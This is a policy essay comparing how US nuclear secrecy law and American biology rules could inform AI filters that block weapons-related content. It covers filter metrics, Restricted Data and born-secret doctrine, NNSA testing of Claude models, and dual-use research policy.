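# Nuclear secrecy rules and AI filtering, compared with biology

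## The claim and what it would take to prove it

Companies that build large AI models try to keep them from helping anyone make a weapon of mass destruction. They do much of this with AI filters, meaning any automated means of keeping dangerous content out of a model's training data, inputs or outputs. A nuclear filter must distinguish a student's question about how a power reactor runs from a question about how to design a bomb. A biology filter must distinguish a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus infects cells from a question about how to make that virus more dangerous. In both fields, the harmless and harmful questions share vocabulary and a good deal of science.

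Whether AI filtering is easier for nuclear weapons than for biology depends on what filters do and on what "easier" means. The main reason to expect it to be easier is that governments have kept nuclear weapons information secret for decades, so officials have presumably already written down what is dangerous, and an AI developer only needs to borrow their list. Biology is mostly an open science and seems to have no such list.

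### How filters work and how to score them

A conversation filter labels a user's question or a model's answer as harmful or benign. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares its nuclear filter to an email spam filter. Developers usually collect examples of both kinds, have people label them, and train a program to label new text the same way. The program gives each new conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks the answer or sends it for review. A lower threshold catches more harmful questions but also stops more benign ones.

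A training-data filter acts earlier. It screens the documents a model would learn from, or the genetic sequences for specialised biology models, and removes those that fit a description of dangerous material. Developers already do this for other purposes. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes filtering out personal information and sexual abuse material. For biology, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, lists data filtering among the methods meant to keep a model from having harmful knowledge at all.

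The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A person running such a model themselves can leave the conversation filter off. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis of US nuclear law by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, calls filtering such models extremely difficult for this reason. Removing the knowledge beforehand might avoid this problem, but how well that works is still an open research question, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026).

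Three figures describe how well a filter does. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful items are in the first place. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the proportion of all items that are harmful, then

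precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% screens a million conversations, ten of them harmful. It catches nine or ten of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so its precision is roughly 1%. Its overall accuracy, meaning the share of all labels that are right, is 99.9%. A filter that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.999%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a filter detects rare dangers. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes", and that kind of rarity lowers precision no matter how good the written line behind the filter is.

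### The claim in four premises

The nearest thing to an outright statement of the claim is a blog post from Lux Capital, a venture capital firm. Its author contrasts nuclear weapons, whose secrets are mostly unpublished and therefore hard to include in an AI model, with biology and chemistry, where chatbots already contain enough to help someone make a weapon. This is only the secrecy half of the argument, and it is not quite an argument about filters. If the secrets never reached the training data, a filter has little to remove. To show that nuclear content is easy to *filter*, one also has to show that the secrecy system produced a line that a developer can use. The full claim is therefore a reconstruction, with different authors supplying its parts:

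1. A written boundary separates sensitive nuclear information from the rest.
2. The boundary tracks danger: what lies inside it would help someone build a weapon, and what lies outside would not.
3. People can turn the boundary into labels that a machine can learn from.
4. Biology has no equivalent boundary.

The safest of these claims is that a written boundary exists. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) is a public guide to the topics and terms that suggest a document may contain Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that US law makes secret by default. The boundary has also moved. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) records that officials repeatedly released information with commercial uses, including material on civilian reactors and on reprocessing.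 The student's reactor question falls outside the restricted area partly because of those releases.

It is much less certain that the secrecy line separates dangerous information from harmless information. The best support comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI accepts there that basic information about weapon design is public, but holds that the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is substantial and secret. Lackner and Kara (2025), however, write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a group without state backing might manage to build a crude device from public information, citing a 2006 article. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI has a more sophisticated weapon in mind. But the crude device is the one that matters for a filter aimed at terrorists, and for that device the secrecy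 line may be in the wrong place. A filter that copied the line exactly would let through any dangerous information that is already public and block any harmless material that officials had marked secret.

Anthropic's filter is the evidence for the step from boundary to labels. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators written so that the company's staff were allowed to read it, and they built the filter from that list. So officials and a company can turn a boundary into labels. It is less clear that they succeeded because of the secrecy rules, since NNSA staff had first spent a year probing Claude models in a secure setting, and the list drew on what they learned. Experts working without secrecy rules might have produced something similar.

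The premise about biology was easier to defend a few years ago. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), which proposes sorting knowledge by risk and controlling who can obtain it, points out that existing frameworks mostly sort organisms and compounds. A filter has to sort pieces of knowledge, so experts would need to divide the know-how for handling a dangerous pathogen into separate kinds and judge how often each serves a harmless purpose.

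People have since begun to write such lines. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions that divides biology into a very narrow band of potentially catastrophic topics, a band of biomedical research open to misuse, and a broad remainder that models should answer freely. For training data, Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) start from the close link between a model's capabilities and the kind of data it learned from. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would protect a narrow band of biological data and leave most of it open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). None of these proposals and tests has the force of law, so they weaken the premise only if "equivalent" means any usable written boundary rather than a legal one.

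### Four meanings of "easier"

Even if we grant all four premises, "nuclear is easier to filter" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

The claim could mean that deciding what counts as dangerous takes less work and causes less disagreement in the nuclear field than in biology. In principle, the nuclear field has a head start here.

It could also mean that labelling examples is easier. Whoever applies the line to thousands of questions or documents must understand it and have permission to see what lies beyond it. Secrecy makes this harder for nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not show Anthropic everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they settled on invented test questions. The Frontier Model Forum calls the restrictions on nuclear information a significant barrier for AI companies trying to work out how harm might occur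 and how to test for it. Lackner and Kara suspect that the perceived need for secret information is one reason AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. Much of virology is in published papers, which a virologist can label without a security clearance.

A third possible meaning is that a developer or an outsider can more easily check whether the filter works and whether the model behind it is dangerous. Before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics probe a version without safety training. They worked without classified information or Restricted Data, which limited what the tests could show. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

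Checking is also difficult in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that a study of whether AI helps people make biological weapons could itself break the law or a treaty, or spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers therefore often measure how much AI helps with harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that AI's contribution is also hard to measure because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work depends on unwritten skill. It is hard to say which field is easier to check. An agency could in principle remove much of the nuclear obstacle by granting permission, but permission would not make biological measurements less noisy.

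Lastly, "easier" could mean that less harm follows when the filter fails. A filter that detects 95% of harmful questions lets through one in twenty, and how much harm follows depends on what else the person asking would need to cause it.

### Scarcity as a rival explanation

Lackner and Kara call access to nuclear material the main bottleneck for a group trying to build a bomb without state backing, and note that most of this material is kept in facilities with armed guards and fortified barriers. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that the principal obstacle is material "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge".

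This suggests another explanation for why nuclear filtering looks easy. If lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to building a weapon, a nuclear filter can miss many dangerous questions without anyone being harmed. It will then look successful whether or not it separates dangerous questions from safe ones well.

Two other features of the field have the same effect. The first is that few people have a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions about weapon design, so a developer can refuse nearly all of them with little harm to legitimate users. In biology, by contrast, vaccine researchers routinely work close to the material a developer would want to block. The evidence for this first feature is thin. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, but it gives no count and does not separate weapons questions from the rest. The second feature is that a single agency is in charge.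 A developer with a nuclear question can go to the NNSA, which FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes as the agency that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile. That advantage is hard to separate from secrecy, since the agency's authority over what is sensitive comes partly from the secrecy laws.

The international reports on AI safety, which independent experts write with advisers from about 30 countries, lean towards scarce materials as the explanation for the lower nuclear risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) did not assess nuclear risk, citing a lack of scientific work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) rated the risk of AI spreading nuclear and radiological weapons as lower than the chemical and biological risk, primarily because the materials are so hard to get. It also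 gave some weight to information, concentrating on chemical and biological weapons because both the materials and the relevant information are easier to find. It did not mention secrecy rules as a help to filtering.

By 2026 the weapons section of Bengio and colleagues' report dealt only with biological and chemical risks, and mentioned nuclear weapons just once, in a description of Anthropic's safety thresholds. The report says that one AI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Of 375 specialised AI tools for biology in one survey, only 3% had any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues remain unsure how far such abilities raise the real risk, because making a biological weapon also takes materials and practical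 skill. Biology therefore still has a material barrier, though a lower one than nuclear weapons have.

OpenAI gave both explanations in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological risk from the dangers it tracks most closely to a group for further research. Its reasons included the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment, and the legal controls on information.

Contrary to the claim, the Frontier Model Forum reports that harmful knowledge can be harder to isolate in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry, because much of the danger lies in getting past the defences of a particular site, as it would for any critical infrastructure. This finding comes from workshops that covered only the theft of material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. The organisers left out weapon design because it would have required secret information. The finding still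 shows that a list of weapon secrets would miss some dangerous nuclear questions.

The two explanations predict different things. If secrecy rules make the difference, filters should do better on nuclear topics the official rules cover than on dangerous nuclear topics they leave out, and biology should become easier to filter once someone writes equally explicit rules for it. If scarcity makes the difference, better rules would do little to change how much harm a failure causes. One could test the rules' contribution directly by building one filter from the official indicators and another from a description that independent physicists write using only open literature, then running both on the same questions. The physicists might need legal advice first because, as Zhang and Henderson explain, US law can treat nuclear weapons information as secret even when someone has worked it out from public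 sources.

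## What nuclear secrecy law defines

One sentence of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data. The sentence lists subjects and, read literally, covers running a civilian power station as fully as designing a bomb. Officials have since specified which of this information the public may know, partly in published rules that an AI developer can copy and partly in guides that most developers cannot see.

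### The definition, limb by limb

*Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), from the CIA's released files, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data that officials have declassified or moved to another category no longer counts.

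The weapons part of the definition covers much more than blueprints. The U.S. Department of Energy's public booklet of subject indicators lists as sensitive the drawings and dimensions of weapon parts, the size of the stockpile, and past and present military storage sites for weapons. Officials have moved much of this military information into a related secret category, Formerly Restricted Data. A historian's question about which countries hosted American bombs in the 1960s may therefore touch on secret information, although the answer would not help anyone build a bomb. Studies of radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, can also be covered, because the Act's definition of atomic energy includes the energy of radioactive decay.

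The part of the definition about materials covers how plutonium and enriched uranium are produced. According to the booklet, nobody can build a weapon without such material, so withholding the details of efficient production may discourage those who want one. This makes secrecy and scarcity harder to separate as explanations for the low nuclear risk, since one purpose of the secrecy is to keep the material scarce.

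The energy clause extends the definition to civilian power. Most commercial reactors run on enriched uranium, so "all data concerning" its use to produce energy would cover a textbook chapter on reactor operation, which the definition does not distinguish from a weapons manual.

In the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter, Congress requires officials to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data they can publish without undue risk to the common defence and security, and to remove those data from the category. Officials must also keep Restricted Data under continuous review. The same subchapter makes it national policy to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy, because progress depends on free criticism.

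Those decisions together created the civilian exemption. Officials have released all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors, and on the technologies for producing heavy water. They have kept much of what they know about enriching uranium classified. An AI developer who based a filter on the statute alone would block most of nuclear engineering, so a usable filter has to include the exceptions.

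### How officials decide what to release

The Energy Department has published many of the exceptions in *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present*, a running list whose 2002 edition is public. Each entry briefly states what officials released and when. Someone building a filter can draw benign examples with official backing from the list. It is less useful for finding harmful examples, because it covers only information that has been declassified.

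The criteria for classifying new information are also public. They appear in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's rules for carrying out the Act, which is available online in the eCFR as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. The director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data. To qualify, the information must fall within the statutory definition, and its unauthorised release must be reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the common defence and security.

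The director weighs seven considerations. Two match what an AI filter is for: whether the information would significantly help an adversary develop nuclear weapons, and whether it would help terrorists do so. The others cover more ground:

- whether publication would help someone counter American weapons;
- whether it would damage foreign relations;
- whether the information is already so widely known that keeping it secret would make the whole system look less credible;
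- whether publication would benefit public discussion, education or economic growth;
- whether publication would cut the cost of a government programme or make it more acceptable to the public.

If significant doubt remains after all this, the director may not make the information secret.

These criteria help explain why a fact's secrecy may not match its danger. Officials can keep a fact secret for the sake of an alliance, and they can leave a hazardous fact open because everyone in the field knows it. Both choices may be sensible for a government, but they rest on diplomacy and credibility, which are irrelevant to a filter.

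Before applying the criteria, officials start with two lists. Six areas are presumed secret, including detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons and the features of naval reactors that civilian reactors do not share. Fourteen areas are presumed open, including basic science, civilian power reactors, the reprocessing of used fuel (unless it reveals secret production figures) and anything solely about public health or the environment.

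These lists are the closest the public rules come to a labelling scheme for an AI filter. Some entries would convert easily into labels, but others differ only by degree. For example, "general descriptions" of how nuclear material is produced are presumptively open, while "details of the critical steps" are presumptively secret. Under the regulation, these presumptions generally hold, but not always, and new information in an open area may still be secret.

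### Guides, reviewers and the rule of silence

Classification guides state, topic by topic, whether specific information is classified and at what level. The level depends on the damage officials would expect from a leak: exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret, serious damage for Secret, and undue risk for Confidential. The department reviews guides that contain Restricted Data topics at least every five years.

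Trained reviewers apply the guides to documents. They may decide only on subjects they know, and they must retrain every two years. They must base each decision on a guide, an official bulletin or an earlier document marked paragraph by paragraph. If no guidance fits, the reviewer must refer the question to the Office of Classification, which has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers it and 90 days to reach a decision if the information is new. Until then, everyone must protect the document at least at the Secret level.

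An AI filter has no such pause and must score each question as it arrives, including questions nobody foresaw. A developer can send uncertain cases to human staff, but they would need to consult the guides, which are mostly closed to them. Under the eCFR text, even when a guide is not itself secret, agencies must limit access to people with a need to know.

The U.S. Department of Energy does offer non-specialists the booklet, which it wrote for government employees who review old files. They can use it to pick out documents for someone qualified to check, but the department says it will not help them determine what is secret. The key words in it must be read in context. For example, "barrier" should prompt a referral in a document about uranium production, but not in one about fences. When in doubt, the employee should refer the document, because the department would rather receive a hundred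 needless referrals than have one secret released by mistake.

The director should therefore lean towards openness when unsure whether new information should be secret, while an employee who is unsure about a document should lean towards referring it. This combination works because an expert reviews what the key words flag and clears the false alarms. A developer who copied only the key words would get the department's high false-positive rate without the expert who corrects it, and each false alarm might mean refusing to answer a student.

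Another rule makes it hard for outsiders to use that expert's help. Anyone with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy, or the secret status, of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. The rule exists because a public document may contain a correct secret among several wrong guesses, and an official comment would show an adversary which is which. But a developer needs labellers to sort public documents into secret and harmless. On the face of it, a cleared physicist who did this for a company without clearances would break the rule with every label.

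A developer that does this work alone also risks assembling a collection that officials could treat as secret. Under Part 1045, they may do so with a large collection of unclassified items if the selection, arrangement or completeness of the items adds enough value. A carefully chosen set of the most dangerous public documents on nuclear weapons is a good training set for a filter, but it is also the kind of collection this compilation rule describes. The NNSA's risk indicators for Anthropic avoided both problems because officials wrote them.

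### Information that is controlled but not secret

The government also controls some nuclear information that is not secret. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information covers certain details of nuclear facilities, facility security and weapon components whose spread could make theft, sabotage or illegal weapon production more likely. Safeguards Information, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees, covers the physical protection of licensed sites and materials. Information about the Navy's reactors has its own category, and the booklet tells reviewers to refer documents containing it even when the information is not secret.

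These categories cover some of the site-security questions that, on the Frontier Model Forum's evidence, a list of weapon secrets would miss. But they are set out in different rules that different bodies oversee, so nuclear secrecy law draws several lines rather than a single "nuclear line".

Part 810 of the same title, an export regulation, governs when people subject to US law may share unclassified nuclear technology with foreign recipients or assist nuclear work abroad. Some transfers need specific permission from the Energy Department, while information that is already public is exempt. Whether a transfer is allowed therefore often depends on who receives the information and where. The text of a question usually doesn't reveal the user's nationality, so a developer cannot apply Part 810 by labeling text alone. Controls on who may open an account would work better.

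| Layer | What it settles | Can an AI developer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The subjects that count as Restricted Data | Yes |
| Part 1045 | The criteria for secrecy and the presumptions | Yes |
| Published declassification list | Particular facts that officials have released | Yes |
| Subject and key-word booklet | What should prompt a referral to an expert | Yes |
| Classification guides | What is secret, topic by topic, and at what level | Only with a need to know, plus a clearance if the guide is secret |
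| Controlled unclassified categories | Further details of sites, security and components | The defining rules, yes; the information itself, only with authorisation |
| Part 810 | Which transfers of technology abroad need permission | Yes |

### A question about reactor fuel

Suppose someone asks an AI model how a commercial power reactor is fuelled. Under the statute alone, the answer would be Restricted Data because it concerns the use of enriched uranium to produce energy. Part 1045 reverses that result by listing civilian power reactors and the nuclear fuel cycle as presumptively open subjects. The booklet confirms that officials have declassified the design and operation of commercial reactors. Because a developer can read the written rule, labelling this example as benign takes no clearance and very little judgement.

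Suppose the person asks where the enriched uranium comes from. The presumption for civilian reactors expressly excludes enrichment technology. A general account of what enrichment is and why reactors need it still falls under the presumption for general descriptions, so the model can give one. If the person keeps asking for more detail, the conversation will eventually move from general description to the details of a critical step, and the public rules do not mark where that happens. A trained reviewer would look for that point in a guide. A developer without the guide has to guess, and will probably set the threshold well short of the secret area.

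A question comparing the fuel with a submarine's raises a different problem. Naval reactors are largely secret, and according to the booklet, comparing a commercial reactor with a naval one may reveal secret information even though the commercial half is public. Under a general rule in Part 1045, two unclassified facts can become secret when someone combines them in a particular way. A filter would miss such combinations if it scored each sentence separately. It would have to assess the whole answer, and perhaps the whole conversation.

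The written rules thus help mainly with questions that are plainly harmless. This is valuable because students and journalists presumably ask many such questions, and blocking them would be a nuisance. Near the boundary, where clear rules would help a filter most, the decision depends on guides that the developer cannot read or on people who are not allowed to comment.

### Born secret and AI models

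Under the doctrine known as "born secret", information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whether it originates in a weapons laboratory or in a student's notebook. Most government secrets, by contrast, become secret only when an official decides to classify them.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the doctrine could apply to AI. If a model's answer contained instructions for building a nuclear weapon, the answer might be Restricted Data even if the model had assembled it entirely from public sources. They argue that if anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the weights, or the part that encodes the secrets, might also be born secret from the moment training encoded the information. With a closed model, perhaps only the outputs would be, because the developer can filter them.

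The wording of Part 1045 gives this reading some support that their post does not mention. The rules apply to any person, including a corporation, who generates information with the potential to be Restricted Data. The "matter" that can contain secrets includes electronic data in any form. Anyone who intends to publish matter that potentially contains Restricted Data must first have the department review it. Read literally, the rules could require a developer to submit an open-weight model for review before release if there were reason to think the weights held such information.

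Under the same regulation, when a private person produces information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may declare it Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the task, and the department must publish a notice. This provision is in tension with the regulation's presumption that new information within the definition is secret until officials decide. The procedure suits a single manuscript or invention, but it is hard to see how it would work for a model that writes a new answer for every user.

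Communicating secret information is also not always a crime. According to Zhang and Henderson, a person commits an offence by communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. A developer that tries to block dangerous answers plainly lacks that intent, but Zhang and Henderson see a risk that a court could find it had reason to believe. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, the court seemed to assume that the publisher had reason to believe once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful. A court might treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its own models.

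The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the magazine knew exactly which article it meant to print and the government had objected to that article, whereas a developer does not know in advance what its model will write. A developer comes closer to the magazine's position if its own tests have produced a dangerous answer and it releases the model unchanged. This gives companies an incentive not to test carefully or warn candidly, because doing either gives a prosecutor more evidence of what they knew. As a remedy, Zhang and Henderson propose that the government publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use too.

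The Constitution may also limit what the government can do. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the First Amendment's protection of free speech would apply to government limits on AI models and research. They conclude that it probably does not cover model weights, because weights act as instructions to a machine and express nothing that people discuss with one another. They think it probably protects a model's outputs, as speech that a human user creates with a tool and that other people have a right to hear.

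Zhang and Henderson's analysis is mainly about licensing AI models and making AI research secret, but it also applies to AI answers to nuclear questions. A government that wants to forbid a publication in advance must show that the publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and an appeal to national security is not enough by itself. A court might find that a working bomb design meets this standard, but the government would have more difficulty showing this for an answer that is vague, partly wrong, or repeats a library book. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case for restricting open weights than for policing individual answers. Zhang and Henderson also think the need is most urgent for open weights, since nobody can recall them after release.

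Mark and Scher's caution about the doctrine carries more weight because they favour strong controls on dangerous AI. They find only one case in which a court directly addressed born secrets, the *Progressive* case. A single trial court decided it, the government later dropped it, and no other court has to follow it. Prosecutions over Restricted Data are rare, partly because a trial could expose more secrets. In 2008, prosecutors used espionage law to charge Ben-Ami Kadish with passing documents to an Israeli agent, even though some of the documents contained Restricted Data. The doctrine remains law, but nobody can say with confidence how it would fare in a case against an AI company.

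Companies can still filter voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private firms. The born-secret doctrine gives developers an unusually strong reason to block nuclear answers, but it also makes the filter riskier to build, because even an invented example of a harmful answer might be Restricted Data if it is realistic enough to be useful for training.

The doctrine is American, and other nuclear states have different rules. Britain relies mainly on the Official Secrets Act 1989, which chiefly covers information from officials and government contractors. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also applies to private citizens, who can commit an offence by passing on information about plant for producing or using atomic energy without the government's consent. That offence does not cover information that has already lawfully become public, an exception the American definition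 lacks. The two systems also overlap, since Part 1045 keeps some information about British and Canadian programmes within Restricted Data. A company with users in Britain and the United States cannot assume that the same information is restricted in both.

### The NNSA's role and the rules in force in 2026

The NNSA tests AI models, but under Part 1045 other offices in the Energy Department decide what is secret, in some cases jointly with the Department of Defense. The NNSA contributes weapons expertise and a place to use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model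 produced anything dangerous.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 then called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, which made an existing pilot part of a wider government effort. A presidential memorandum directs agencies and does not by itself oblige a private company to hand over a model. Anthropic took part by agreement. But Zhang and Henderson note that under the Atomic Energy Act, officials who suspect that a model discloses nuclear secrets can subpoena its developer so they can evaluate its outputs.

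The memorandum is a weak basis for permanent testing because a later president can replace it without Congress. Axios reported in November 2024 that it was unclear whether the partnerships would survive the change of administration. Anthropic's work with the NNSA continued long enough to produce a filter, but this does not show that the 2024 instruction still binds anyone in late 2026.

The secrecy rules are more firmly established, although they too came under pressure in 2026. In May, following a presidential order to clear out old rules, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many of the department's regulations. Most would have lapsed after one year. The department gave Part 1045 five years, until 13 July 2031, because it helps protect nuclear information, and the Secretary could have extended it again.

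That rule never took effect. The Department of Energy had promised to withdraw it if it received significant objections, and did so on 9 July 2026, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports. The eCFR contents for 13 July show no expiry clause in Part 1045, and an eCFR copy from later that month still includes the regulation. But the withdrawal did not cancel the department's companion proposal, which had identical dates, so an expiry date could return. If Part 1045 lapsed, Restricted Data would remain secret because the Act defines it, but the published criteria and presumptions would disappear, and they are the part of the system that an AI developer can most easily use.

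## What biology's rules define

No American statute makes a fact about a virus secret because of its subject, but biologists still work under many rules. A laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria must register with the government, people who handle the bacteria must pass an FBI check, and a grant application for risky work may have to go through several committees. Almost all of these rules govern organisms, experiments or public money. An AI developer could learn from them which microbes officials consider dangerous, but very little about which text to block.

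### Open unless an official decides otherwise

The main American policy on scientific openness is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from research at American universities, but they mostly chose not to restrict unclassified work. The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial or proprietary work. An agency that wants to control such research for national security reasons must classify it. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how the scientists it funds conduct or report their work unless a statute allows it.

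NSDD-189's policy of openness applies to both physics and biology. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear information, but Congress has passed no similar law for pathogens, so biology remains open.

Officials classify some biological information. A 2009 presidential order, which governs most government secrets, lets them classify information about weapons of mass destruction and about weaknesses in the country's defences. In December 2001, soon after anthrax letters killed five people, President Bush gave the health secretary power to classify information as Secret. But the 2009 order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it forbids classifying basic research with no clear link to national security. A privately funded virologist cannot create a government secret by accident, as a physicist can under the born-secret doctrine. Outsiders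 cannot measure how much classified biodefence information exists, but these limits keep its scope narrow, and most of what a biology filter has to sort is in the open literature.

Export controls come closer to regulating knowledge. The Commerce Department's regulations cover listed pathogens and toxins and also the technology for developing or producing them, but they do not apply to published information or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Publication therefore ends the control, whereas Restricted Data can remain classified after a newspaper has printed it. A filter that followed the export rules would allow every journal article, including the few that most worry biosecurity specialists.

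One federal criminal statute does apply directly to biological know-how. It is a crime to teach others to make a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, if the teacher intends someone to use the lesson for a violent crime or knows that the learner plans to. Sharing the same text can therefore be legal or criminal depending on what the speaker intends or knows, which a filter cannot determine from the text alone.

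### Lists of organisms

The select agent list is the closest thing biology has to an official catalogue of dangers. It covers around sixty bacteria, viruses, toxins and other agents that threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture control who may possess, use or transfer them. Laboratories also need advance approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on.

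The list covers some genetic material, including DNA or RNA that could produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A scientist needs to register to keep such a molecule in a freezer, but not to download the same sequence as text from a public database. An AI model deals only in text, so developing one never requires registration under these rules.

A developer could still use the names as key words, much as the Energy Department's booklet uses "barrier", but they too appear in harmless documents. Anthrax, for example, appears in veterinary manuals, histories of the 2001 letters and instructions for vaccinating cattle. A list of names also misses a naturally mild microbe that someone has made more dangerous in a laboratory.

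Other biosafety rules cover laboratory practice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, makes its rules a condition of its grants, and they apply to work with genetically engineered material. In an August draft, NIH (2026) proposed extending them to natural disease agents, toxins and prions, though they would still apply only to laboratory research. The comment period closed on 19 October without a final decision.

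### Dual-use policy from 2012 to 2026

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Policies on it are the biology rules that most resemble rules about knowledge, because the harm can come from a result as well as from an organism.

The government adopted its first such policy in March 2012, during a dispute over whether to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The policy listed 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and a 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to apply these lists too. A project that matched both lists was of concern only if reviewers could reasonably anticipate results that someone could misuse directly. If they saw a risk that no precaution could reduce enough, the funding agency could classify the work in line with NSDD-189, stop paying for it, or ask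 the scientists to leave details out of their paper.

A policy of May 2024 covered many more microbes. It applied to all the select agents and many other pathogens that biosafety experts rank as high-risk, with a separate category for work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. It also encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could help design such pathogens. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (broadly, experiments that make a biological agent more harmful). NIH's *Implementation Update* of 7 May gave scientists the order's definitions, and a June *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend the affected projects.

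On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy "for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research". It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and deliberately moves from lists to an assessment of risk. Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of scientific societies, explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier frameworks were based on a limited list of regulated pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent that can cause disease or other harm in a living organism, or spoil food, water or equipment.

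What remains is a list of seven outcomes, close to the seven kinds of experiment from 2012:

- making an agent's effects more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

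On susceptibility, the 2025 order mentioned only human populations, and the 2026 policy adds animals and plants. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules and so could not have been on any list of known pathogens.

The US government will not fund research that could seriously harm society if it aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of doing so. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review by an independent body. The policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible harms, and it lists restrictions on sharing information among the safeguards that a research plan can include. But it leaves publication largely to the journals, which "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts, and it gives developers no description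 of dangerous text.

In November 2026, about 18 months after the president ordered the old rules replaced, agencies had not yet put the new policy fully into practice. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy on 28 July, while the agency was still working out how to apply it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for the school's researchers with entries up to 16 November, still describes agency guidance as something to watch for and potentially dangerous projects as paused.

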